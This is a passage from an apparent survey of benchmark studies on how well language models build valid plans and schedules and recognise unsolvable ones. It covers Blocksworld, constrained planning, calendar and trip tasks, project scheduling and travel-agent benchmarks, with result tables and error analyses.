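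o1-preview did much better, but its accuracy fell on harder problems. With random strings as names, it solved 224 of the 600 problems. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 of the smaller problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average with the ordinary names.

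### Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026

Two model generations later, the same kind of test produced very different results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains. The tasks are far larger than the PlanBench problems, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the formal PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and could not use tools. VAL checked every plan. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 360 and includes models added in a revised version of the paper.

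| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models** | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| **Conventional planners** | | |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The best language models can now plan, although the 2024 results seemed to show that language models couldn't. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. The classical planners DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

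The totals don't show how much results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the best planner solved 38, and 44 in Childsnack, where the best planner solved 31. Both domains repeat the same pattern of actions many times. In Rovers, the model solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. In Miconic, the model solved 36 and each of the three planners solved 45.

Training data could explain some of the success, but recognising a domain doesn't seem to have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much. From the model's reasoning text, Corrêa and colleagues found that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, for example by identifying Sokoban from the pattern of boxes and grid squares, but never the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't.

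Other models still depend on familiar words. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms for facts in Blocksworld step by step without otherwise changing the problems. The tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model never declined to give a plan, which was right because the problems were solvable. Every additional failure was therefore a malformed or impossible action.

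Language models and planners with similar scores can also fail in different ways. A conventional planner of this kind is sound, meaning that any plan it returns is valid, and it returns nothing if it runs out of time. A language model can return an invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues counted only the plans that VAL accepted, but a user without a validator would have no such check on Gemini 3.1 Pro's output for the 115 tasks it failed. Counting valid plans also gives no credit for recognising an unsolvable task, so Gemini's lead over the planners does not measure how often it detects one.

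### What added constraints do

Real requests often come with a condition that the standard domains lack. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoPE, a benchmark that adds one sentence to familiar problems. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the task is to put the blue block on the red one, which normally takes four steps. Requiring the yellow block to move immediately after the red one raises the number to six. Forbidding any stack from ever containing more than one block makes the task unsolvable. Some additions make a task easier. For example, stating that all the blocks start on the table leaves only two steps.

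The table shows the percentage of correct answers when two reasoning models wrote the plans directly. In the CoinCollector domain, the task is to find a coin in a house. Each set has 100 problems.

| Problem set | Gemini-3-Flash, without and with a constraint | DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking mode), without and with a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 to 15 blocks | 98 → 59 | 92 → 48 |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | 97 → 42 | 68 → 25 |
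| Blocksworld with disguised names | 88 → 25 | 33 → 12 |
| CoinCollector | 93 → 57 | 84 → 48 |

Gemini-3-Flash's performance didn't fall much when problems had only more blocks or only disguised names, but it fell a great deal when either change was combined with a constraint. Huang and colleagues conclude that good results on the standard problems overstate what the models can do. The errors they list include using actions whose preconditions don't hold, ignoring constraints and giving plans for problems that have no solution.

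That last type of error complicates the scores. Huang and colleagues let some constrained problems have no solution and don't say how many. They prompt the model for "the plan that would solve this problem" and give it no way to answer that none exists. The score is the percentage of plans that pass the validator, so an unsolvable problem apparently counts as a failure whatever the model replies. The definition of a constraint in the paper's appendix also excludes sentences that rule out every plan, which doesn't fit the example about single-block stacks.

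Another of their results suggests that unsolvable problems don't explain all of Gemini-3-Flash's failures on the 100 constrained Blocksworld problems. The model failed 41 of them when it planned directly, but it got 76 right when it wrote and revised a formal description and left the search to a conventional planner. If each of those 76 answers was a valid plan, at most 24 problems were unsolvable, so at least 17 of the 41 failures were on problems that had a valid plan.

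*LexiCon* avoids this difficulty by keeping every problem solvable. Its generator adds constraints on what must hold throughout the plan, at some point, or after some other event, and selects ones that lengthen the shortest plan. In one example, reaching a red ball in a grid of rooms takes four actions. If the green door must stay locked and a purple box must end up in another room, the shortest plan takes 14.

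OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of the Blocksworld problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Each figure comes from 30 problems, and a valid plan with even one unnecessary step didn't count. But with ten constraints, most models usually failed to produce any valid plan.

Three replies to the red ball problem show how the plans went wrong. The plan from o3 began by picking up the purple box, although the agent wasn't facing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plan had the agent drop the box while facing a door, when the rules require an empty space in front of it. DeepSeek-R1's plan left the box where it was and sent the agent straight to the ball, without accounting for the constraint. The first two errors seem to come from failing to track where the agent stood, the same kind of mistake as trying to pick up B while the arm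 still holds A.

### o1-preview on goals that no plan can reach

Sometimes the sole purpose of planning is to find out whether a goal is unreachable. Someone checking the security of a computer network, for example, wants to know that no sequence of steps would let an attacker in. OpenAI presented o1 as better than earlier models at identifying unsolvable problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested that claim in a 2024 study.

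They took 100 of the small Blocksworld problems and made each goal impossible by adding one condition of the form "x is on y". For instance, if the goal is to have B on C, adding "A on C" makes it impossible because only one block can sit directly on another. They gave o1-preview the full formal description, so it couldn't count A as "on" B when A is on C and C is on B. They also measured how often the model wrongly declared the 600 solvable problems impossible. All figures in the table are percentages except those in the last row.

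| Response | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| **100 unsolvable problems** | | |
| Declared the problem unsolvable (detection) | 27 | 16 |
| Returned an empty plan | 19 | 5 |
| Returned a full plan (false plan) | 54 | 79 |
| **600 solvable problems** | | |
| Declared the problem unsolvable (false abstention) | 0 | 11.5 |
| **Detection rate minus false-abstention rate, in points** | **27** | **4.5** |

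An empty plan is correct only if the goal already holds at the start, so Valmeekam and colleagues counted the 19% of replies that were empty plans as wrong. A more lenient reader might take them as reports that no plan exists, which would raise the share of acceptable replies to 46%. More than half of the replies would still be full plans for an unreachable goal.

With random names, o1-preview declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, only 4.5 points below its rate for the unsolvable ones. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 7.6 points either way, so the result is compatible with no ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart. With ordinary names, the model never called a solvable problem impossible, so its 27 correct detections reflect a real but limited ability.

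The false abstentions may have occurred because o1-preview sometimes gave up on a problem and reported it as impossible. But failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. For this reason, Debnath and colleagues excluded 74 of their 200 Blocksworld problems after a program that systematically tries action sequences up to a limit found no plan for them.

Models before o1-preview generally scored 0% on both rates, so they almost never called any problem impossible. They showed no ability to detect infeasibility on the difference measure, and o1-preview improved on this with 27 points on ordinary names.

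### Fifty tasks with a formal model behind them

Like PlanBench, the October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues presents its tasks in English and checks the answers against formal rules, but it also includes unsolvable tasks. Its 50 tasks are split evenly across five domains, and two tasks in each domain are unsolvable. Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper (a robot that carries balls between rooms) are established domains. The other two are new, so that models are unlikely to have seen them in training. One involves distributing traffic over servers with limited capacity, and the other involves placing patients in suitable hospital beds. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks have between 2 and 63 steps.

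The unsolvable tasks are slightly altered versions of solvable ones. In Blocksworld, the goal requires a loop of blocks, such as A on B, B on C and C on A. In the server domain, one server has less capacity than it needs. In one Gripper task, neither of the robot's grippers starts out free or holding a ball, so the robot can never pick anything up.

The study has an offline and an online setting. Offline, the model returns a complete plan or the word UNSOLVABLE. Online, it acts as an agent, taking one action at a time, and can check the current state at any time. An action whose preconditions don't hold ends the attempt, because such an action could be unsafe or physically impossible in a real system.

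An agent planning online can read the whole task with four calls, work out a plan exactly as it would offline, and then carry it out step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this strategy does at least as well as offline planning if the agent has enough calls, and they set the call limits high enough to allow it. Any worse result online therefore comes from how the agent behaves.

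They tested four models, each with six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online. The table shows each model's best success rate on the 40 solvable tasks and its total detections on the unsolvable ones across all prompting methods or agent designs.

| Model | Best success offline (%) | Best success online (%) | Detections offline (of 60) | Detections online (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
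| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 40.0 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0 | 32.5 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 1 |

Precondition violations were the main failure in both settings. Offline, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, depending on the prompting method, and these plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that missed the goal even though every step was possible were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%. Of the successful plans, 83% were as short as possible.

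Online, an impossible action ended about two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks. The instructions advised the agents to look at the state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the attempts in which they acted, they never looked. This explains why the agents gained nothing from being able to look, but not why they did worse than offline, where they couldn't look. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan and relied on assumptions about the state that they rarely checked.

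The prompting method mattered less than the model. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its offline success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%, but no difference between methods remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The most elaborate method, which has the model generate and score several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a simple request and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

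The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts, 22 offline and 10 online. Gemini 2.0 Flash with one offline method and GPT-4o with the simplest agent design did best, each recognising four of the ten unsolvable tasks. When a second model call reviewed each action before the agent took it, none of the four models recognised any.

Thirteen of the 22 offline detections came from the single Gripper task in which the robot can't pick up a ball. Each task had 24 offline attempts, so the models recognised this one more than half the time. On the other nine tasks, they made 9 detections in 216 attempts, or 4.2%. The Gripper conflict is probably easier to detect because the description of the starting state shows that the first useful action is impossible. In the loop of blocks, each action seems to make progress until the last condition, so a model has to consider the conditions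 together to see that they clash. An average over these ten tasks therefore does little to predict how a model would do on a different mix of conflicts.

The results also show that a model that can build plans may still fail to recognise when no plan exists. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but recognised only three of the ten unsolvable ones, although it had the rules, the goal and the option to answer UNSOLVABLE in every case. In the online tests, about nine in ten of the cases where agents missed an infeasibility ended with an impossible action, so the agents kept trying to reach the goal until a step failed.

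Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study dates from October 2026, but they deliberately chose older models without long reasoning, because researchers had developed the prompting methods and agent designs for such models, and a reasoning model already does part of what these methods add. They ran each combination once, and they note that models trained for long reasoning may behave differently. Corrêa and colleagues' results make that very plausible for building plans, since GPT-4.1, which also lacks long reasoning, solved 20 of their 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. For unsolvable tasks, o1-preview's 27% dates from the very beginning of long-reasoning models, and GPT-6.1 Sol's near-perfect score on *BANGLAPLAN* is for everyday requests, not formal domains.

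## Schedules that break time, order or capacity limits

In Blocksworld the arm does one thing at a time, so a validator only has to check whether each step is possible when its turn comes. Tasks in a schedule last for hours and overlap, so two tasks can each start at a permitted time and still need the same machine during the same hour. This conflict is easy to miss when reading the schedule one job at a time.

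### Four ways a schedule can fail

The project-scheduling benchmark *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) sorts the errors into four main types. In the table, task *i* starts at time *s*ᵢ and lasts *p*ᵢ.

| Violation | What the rule requires | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Task *j* starts only after its prerequisite *i* has ended | *s*ⱼ ≥ *s*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ |
| Overlap | Tasks *i* and *j* never run at the same time | *s*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ ≤ *s*ⱼ or *s*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ ≤ *s*ᵢ |
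| Capacity | The running tasks never use more of a resource than there is | total demand at time *t* ≤ capacity at time *t* |
| Time window | Task *i* starts no earlier than *r*ᵢ and ends no later than *d*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ ≥ *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ ≤ *d*ᵢ |

Using a machine while it is closed for repairs is a capacity violation, because its capacity is then zero.

Suppose a workshop has two machines, each of which handles one job at a time. Job 1 needs machine 1 for 3 hours and then machine 2 for 2 hours. Job 2 needs machine 1 for 2 hours and then machine 2 for 4 hours. The customer wants both jobs within 7 hours, and a model proposes this schedule:

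| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job 2 | hours 0 to 2 | hours 2 to 6 |
| Job 1 | hours 2 to 5 | hours 5 to 7 |

The error is in the last column, where machine 2 has to work on both jobs between hours 5 and 6. The rows look fine on their own, since each job visits the machines in the right order without a gap, and the schedule ends at hour 7.

No valid schedule meets the 7-hour deadline. Machine 2 can't start before hour 2, because neither job leaves machine 1 sooner, and it then has 6 hours of work, so the minimum is 8 hours. The workshop can achieve this by starting job 1 on machine 2 at hour 6. Starting job 2 on machine 2 at hour 1 would remove the overlap and still meet the 7-hour deadline, but job 2 would then be on both machines at once for an hour.

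Without a deadline, this problem has a valid schedule, since the workshop can do one job after the other in 11 hours. The same is true of many scheduling benchmark problems.

### Calendars, meetings and trips

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) was an early test of everyday scheduling. It included 1,000 calendar problems (find a slot for up to seven people), 1,000 meeting problems (see as many friends as possible in one day) and 1,600 trip problems (put 3 to 10 European cities in order, using only direct flights). The prompt contained all the necessary information and five solved examples. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the reference plan exactly.

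The table compares the best original scores with those in a 2026 revision of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used the benchmark to test a planning system. The later scores, in per cent, are for the models on their own.

| Task | Best score in 2024 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 48.9 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 82.9 | 93.0 |
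| Meeting | 47.0 (GPT-4) | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| Trip | 34.8 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 5.3 | 98.4 |

All five 2024 models scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. Zheng and colleagues examined ten incorrect plans by GPT-4o and found that seven used direct flights that didn't exist and three broke the date requirements.

GPT-5.4's 5.3% on trips probably reflects mostly an ambiguity in the question over how to count flight days. One sample request asks for 5 days in Helsinki, 5 in Barcelona and 6 in Florence within a 14-day trip. The stays add up to 16 days, and the reference plan fits them in by counting each of the two flight days for both cities. If each day counts only once, the trip is impossible. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted flight days only for the city of departure, and GPT-5.4 probably did the same.

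When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check a proposed plan for the same trip, it counted 15 days. Its correction resolved a conflict in the dates by dropping two requirements, giving Helsinki and Florence one day less each than the traveller had asked for. All the models tested scored lower when asked to correct their own trip plans.

Exact matching also rejects some valid answers. In one published calendar example, Harold is free all day and Patrick has six free half-hours, but the only reference answer is 9:30 to 10:00. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* found many trip plans that met every constraint but differed from the reference. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with the reference, which added another source of error. When they graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the score for the meeting task varied by 12 points.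 Each of their three runs also covered only 50 problems per task, so the GPT-5.4 and Gemini scores on meetings are effectively equal.

### Adding rules until the schedule breaks

Jain and Wetter avoid the reference-answer problem by checking each schedule against the rules. They raise the difficulty by adding one order requirement between tasks at each level, from one at level 1 to 200 at level 200. The generator rejects any requirement that already follows from the others, so each added requirement further restricts the schedule. There are ten problems per level.

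The first sets contain only order requirements, so solving them only requires listing the tasks in a permitted sequence. A second type adds periods when a resource is unavailable, time windows, and pairs of tasks that must not overlap, with each possible pair having a 75% chance of being restricted this way. In one sample with 12 tasks, 49 of the 66 possible pairs must not overlap. The last set applies the same kinds of rules to a data centre move, in which each server rack must be shut down, removed, transported, installed and tested with a single forklift.

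The table shows the level at which each model first fell below 70% valid schedules, and the most common violation in its invalid ones.

| Model | Order rules only (five layers of tasks) | Mixed rules | Data centre | Most common violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | above 200 | above 200 | 95 | Order (68.4%) |
| o3 | above 200 | above 200 | 49 | Order (93.7%) |
| Grok 4 | above 200 | 40 | 61 | Overlap (48.4%) |
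| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 | Overlap (45.4%) |
| o4-mini | 100 | 25 | 16 | Order (70.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 12 | 13 | Order (41.8%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 39 | 6 | 1 | Order (41.6%) |
| Qwen3 | 22 | 6 | 4 | Order (56.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 1 | Order (64.8%) |

These levels are only a rough guide because each has just ten problems. A model that solved 90% of the problems at every level would have about a nine in ten chance of dropping below 70% on at least one of the 200 levels. The overall score is more stable because it averages the share of valid schedules over all levels, giving level *k* a weight of 2*k*/(200 × 201) so that harder levels count for more. Between the mixed rules and the data centre move, o3's score fell from 0.931 to 0.214 and GPT-5's fell from 0.924 to 0.661, while Grok 4's rose from 0.183 to 0.483. Results on the abstract tasks were therefore a poor predictor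 of results on the realistic version.

Capacity and time-window violations each made up at most about 12% of any model's errors. The problems contain up to 200 order requirements and far fewer deadlines, so there are more chances to break an order rule. The low percentages therefore don't show that capacity and time-window rules are easier for models to follow.

Jain and Wetter conclude that the main difficulty is the interaction between different kinds of rules. The results for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that explanation, but the mixed problems add three kinds of rule at once and also contain more rules in total. Separating the effect of interaction from the effect of the number of rules would require adding each kind alone and comparing problems with the same number of rules.

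One of their examples shows how an invalid schedule can satisfy most of the rules. A model scheduled eight tasks and gave the total duration as 23 time units, although the last task ended at 27. The schedule met every order requirement and time window. But four pairs of tasks overlapped when they shouldn't have, and the model double-booked one resource for four time units by assigning it to a task that didn't need it.

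Moving a task or two would not have repaired that schedule, because no valid schedule ends before time 36. Six of the eight tasks can't overlap with one another, they last 31 units in total, and none can start before time 5. The model underestimated the minimum by 9 units, much as the 7-hour schedule doesn't account for machine 2's workload. The benchmark scores only validity, but the prompt asked for the shortest possible schedule, which may encourage models to pack the tasks too tightly.

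### SCHEDBench

The models in that test are more than a year old. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, August 2026) tested 13 models, most of them newer, on 1,132 problems from standard scheduling libraries. The job-shop problems are larger versions of the two-job example, with up to 100 jobs and 100 machines. In the project problems, activities share limited resources, and in some of these problems each activity can be done in several ways ("modes") that take different amounts of time and resources. The other problems are nurse rosters and university timetables.

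In the main test, the model had to write out the schedule directly, without tools or code. Sharma and Sharma also varied the wording of 470 of the problems without changing the scheduling problem itself. They wrote each one plainly and then with new names, paraphrased rules and a different order of rules. The table shows the percentage of valid schedules on these problems.

| Type of problem | Number | GPT-5.5, plain | GPT-5.5, reworded | Average of 13 models, reworded |
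|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-shop | 100 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 14.8 |
| Nurse rosters, one week | 80 | 100.0 | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| Nurse rosters, 28 days | 69 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Projects, several modes | 100 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 15.0 |
| Projects, one mode | 100 | 82.0 | 20.0 | 3.8 |
| University timetables | 21 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| **All** | **470** | **84.0** | **61.5** | **21.5** |

GPT-5.5 produced 106 fewer valid schedules after the rewording, and projects accounted for 98 of that drop. The underlying problems were identical, so the loss must come from how the model handled the text. Changing only the order of the rules measurably affected how often five of the 13 models broke them. GPT-5.5's median change in that test was zero, although this doesn't rule out large changes on a minority of problems.

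The 4.8% timetable result rests on very little evidence, because it is one valid timetable out of 21. The 28-day rosters barely distinguish between models. With plain wording, nine of the 13 models, from Llama 3.3 to GPT-5.5, each produced exactly 45 valid rosters out of 69.

The job-shop and one-mode project problems have no overall deadline, so a simple program could produce a valid, though very long, schedule for every one by doing one task at a time in a permitted order. Yet most models failed nearly all of these problems, breaking rules they could have met with longer schedules. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have scheduled tasks one at a time. With plain wording, its typical valid answer was only 4.3% worse than the best known one, but the average was 747.1% worse, so a few of its schedules must have been extremely inefficient.

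Sharma and Sharma also had nine of the models, not including GPT-5.5, write code for a solver (a program that searches for a schedule) instead of the schedule itself. This table shows the overall percentage of valid schedules for selected models.

| Model | Direct, plain (470) | Direct, reworded (470) | Direct, reworded (all 1,132) | Solver code, reworded (470) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 61.5 | 55.9 | – |
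| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52.1 | 37.2 | 29.5 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.7 | 32.1 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.3 | 13.2 | 8.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.8 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 solved none of the 100 reworded job-shop problems directly, but it solved all of them with code. It evidently understood the rules well enough to write them down for a solver, but couldn't produce a schedule that followed them without one. Code doesn't always help, though. GPT-5.4 did worse with it on the 28-day rosters (44.9% instead of 56.5%), and Llama 3.3 almost always failed. A solver can also return a wrong schedule because the model encoded the problem incorrectly.

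The direct scores may understate what some models can do. The instructions required the reply to begin with the first line of the schedule, without any written reasoning, and Sharma and Sharma ran each model on its default settings. A model that doesn't reason internally by default therefore had to write the schedule without reasoning first. This could explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, given how much reasoning helped GPT-5.2 in *DEEPPLANNING*.

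### No way to answer that no schedule exists

None of these three benchmarks tests whether a model recognises an impossible schedule. Jain and Wetter run a solver on every new problem and discard those without a valid schedule, and their answer format has fields only for tasks, times and resources. The problems in *SCHEDBench* come with best-known solutions, and the model may output only schedule lines. Zheng and colleagues designed their calendar and trip problems to have a solution, and every answer in their prompts is a plan. *BANGLAPLAN*, by contrast, includes scheduling problems whose correct answer is "infeasible".

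In one meeting problem in *NATURAL PLAN*, Joseph is available from 4:15 to 6:30 and needs 105 minutes, while Andrew is available from 4:30 to 6:15 and needs 30. Even with no travel time, nobody could meet both. But the task is to meet as many friends as possible, so the reference plan leaves Andrew out, and a model can get full marks without mentioning the conflict.

Adding a deadline would turn many of the *SCHEDBench* problems into tests of whether a model can detect an impossible schedule, and the deadline would determine how hard they are. In one published example, ten film scenes have to pass through five rooms. One editing suite has 537 hours of work and can't start before hour 30, so no schedule can take less than 567 hours. The best known schedule takes 590 hours. A model could rule out a 560-hour deadline by adding the suite's hours of work to its earliest start time. A 580-hour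 deadline may also be impossible, but that calculation doesn't prove it.

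## Everyday requests that no plan can satisfy

Some everyday planning benchmarks include requests made impossible by calculating the least that any plan must use and setting the limit below it, just as a 560-hour deadline rules out a film schedule that needs at least 567 hours. *TREK* has impossible requests for trips, and *BANGLAPLAN* has them for errands, rosters and purchases. Both let the model answer explicitly that no plan exists, an option that TravelPlanner and the scheduling benchmarks lacked.

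### Three ways to make a trip impossible

*TREK*, from July 2026, has 800 travel requests, of which 533 are solvable and 267 are impossible. The agent searches an invented database of about 107,000 flights, 39,000 hotels, 56,000 attractions and 10,000 rental cars in 375 cities. This database is the agent's whole world and never changes, so a program can establish that something doesn't exist in it. The impossible requests have three causes, with 89 requests for each:

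- **Missing entity:** the traveller insists on a named hotel, a named attraction or a type of car that none of the cities has.
- **Missing route:** no direct flight connects two cities that the trip has to connect.
- **Insufficient budget:** the traveller offers less than the trip can possibly cost.

One request is for a three-day round trip from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France with two rooms and a budget of $8,400. The database has no direct flight between the two cities. A human travel agent would suggest changing planes, and the trip is impossible only because the instructions forbid connections.

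The budget cases take more work because the program that writes the requests must first calculate *C*_min, the cost of the cheapest plan that meets the constraints, and *C*_floor, the lowest cost that the trip could have. It then multiplies one of them by a random factor.

| Kind of request | Budget | Range if both costs are $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable, tight | 1.02 to 1.10 × *C*_min | $4,080 to $4,400 |
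| Solvable, loose | 1.35 to 1.80 × *C*_min | $5,400 to $7,200 |
| Impossible | 0.55 to 0.92 × *C*_floor | $2,200 to $3,680 |

Another rule keeps every impossible budget at least 5% and at least $50 below the floor, which makes a difference only for trips with a floor under $625. The scoring program then prices each request again, and the generator drops any request whose label doesn't match the intended one. Each solvable request also has a reference plan that gets full marks, which proves that a solution exists.

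This procedure makes it easier to recognise an impossible budget than to meet a tight one. In the $4,000 example, an agent could underestimate the cost of the cheapest plan by almost 8% and still reject every impossible budget. With a tight solvable budget, a plan that costs 10% more than the cheapest is too expensive.

An earlier version of the *TREK* benchmark listed 19 pairs of traveller types as incompatible, including elderly travellers and nightlife enthusiasts. The team then checked the 105,335 hotels, attractions and cars in the database and found that, for each pair, more than 2,300 met both types' needs. With the list in place, agents would have lost marks for correct plans, so the team dropped it and now excludes only real contradictions, such as a solo traveller in a party of four.

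### A refusal has to give the right reason

An agent finishes a task by filling in a form. The form requires both a plan and a statement of whether the trip is feasible, so an agent can't submit an itinerary in the proper format without giving a verdict on it. If the trip isn't feasible, the agent can give the reason in an optional third field.

The instructions name the three causes and tell the agent to refuse only when one of them applies. They also require a plan whenever a valid one exists. They warn that a hotel may exist even if it doesn't appear in the search results, because an ordinary search returns only the top results. The agent must look it up by name.

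A refusal earns credit only if it names the right cause, so "I cannot do this" scores zero. The scoring program determines the cause itself by checking first for a missing entity, then for a missing flight, and then for a budget below the floor. Requiring the cause limits the reward for guessing. A program that rejected every request and always gave the budget as the cause would get 33.3% on the impossible requests, whereas in the classical planning tests the word UNSOLVABLE alone was enough for full credit.

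The instructions also make the task easier, because an agent that knows the three possible causes can check for each. For two of the three, one search that returns no results is enough to show that the request can't be met. Only the budget cases require the agent to compare prices and add them up.

### Results for 15 models

The table shows the results in per cent. The last column is an estimate based on two published figures. For example, GPT-5.6 gave a wrong or missing verdict on about 35 of the 800 requests. Of those 35, 8 were impossible, which leaves about 27 of the 533 solvable requests.

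| Model | Impossible requests refused for the right reason | Solvable requests with a fully correct plan | Solvable requests with a wrong or missing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93.6 | 17.1 | 7 |
| GLM-5 | 91.0 | 13.1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.0 | 4.9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 87.3 | 6.6 | 11 |
| Grok-4.3 | 86.9 | 7.5 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.5 | 11.8 | 10 |
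| Gemma-4-31B | 84.3 | 12.0 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.7 | 10.5 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.5 | 3.9 | 21 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 73.8 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 61.8 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Nova-Pro | 59.9 | 0.0 | 16 |
| Nova-2-Lite | 28.8 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 23.2 | 0.4 | 34 |

Every model did better on the impossible requests (median 84.3%) than on the solvable ones (median 6.6%). The solvable requests are more demanding, since a plan has to pass every applicable check, while a refusal needs one correct reason.

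GPT-5.6 didn't reach its 97.0% detection rate by refusing everything. Even if all 27 of its wrong or missing verdicts on solvable requests were refusals, its false-abstention rate would be about 5%, so the two rates differ by at least about 92 points.

DeepSeek-V3.2 judged feasibility about as reliably as the best models, but hardly any of its plans were fully correct, mainly because they left too little time between activities on the same day. It failed the travel-time check in 85.4% of the tasks where the check applied. Agents could look up the exact minimum travel time with a free tool, but using it did not guarantee a workable schedule. Qwen3-Next-80B used the tool on 95.6% of tasks and still failed the travel-time check 93.8% of the time.

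### What counts as a miss

GPT-5.6 missed 3.0% of the impossible requests and Qwen3-Next-80B missed 76.8%, but these misses may not all be false plans. An agent can also miss an impossible request by refusing for the wrong reason, submitting a malformed answer or using up its searches without submitting anything. *TREK* doesn't report how the misses divide among these outcomes or among the three causes. It does attribute the low rankings of Nova-Pro and Llama-4-Maverick to missing and malformed submissions, so those two models probably gave fewer false plans than their miss rates suggest.

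The totals still limit what a breakdown could show. GPT-5.6 missed eight impossible requests. Even if all eight were budget cases, it would have handled 81 of the 89 budget cases correctly, or 91%, so its high score can't come only from searches that return nothing. A model that never recognised an impossible budget could still reach Llama-4-Maverick's 61.8%.

### Needs that the traveller doesn't spell out

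On solvable requests, GPT-5.6 failed most often by missing needs that the request implied but didn't state. For example, a request may say that a trip is for elderly travellers or people with pets without listing what they need. The agent has to infer those needs and book hotels, attractions and cars that meet them. GPT-5.6 failed this check in 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. Its next most common failure, too little travel time, occurred in 13.3%. Unstated needs were among the two most common failures for all 15 models.

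A plan that fails this check is infeasible only for some needs. A hotel that a wheelchair user can't enter makes a trip unworkable, but a photographer can stay at a hotel without scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages. The scoring program counts both as failures. It can also be too lenient, because one item from the list is usually enough to pass. A hotel with Braille signs and no other accessible features would pass for any disabled traveller. *TREK* acknowledges that the lists are its own choice and that no survey supports them.

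GPT-5.6 met all the opening-hour and travel-time requirements in 86.3% of tasks and went over budget in 5.3%, so the 46.2% is not the share of its plans that a traveller could carry out.

The team couldn't run any Claude models, because the provider blocks access from their location. They ran each model only once, so gaps of one or two tasks between models aren't meaningful.

### Problems that are one unit short

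*BANGLAPLAN*, published by Masud and colleagues in October 2026, contains 744 feasible problems and 256 infeasible ones. Its ten task groups include clinic appointments, ferry journeys, garment factory shifts and the distribution of relief rice. Each prompt includes exact instructions for answering if no plan exists.

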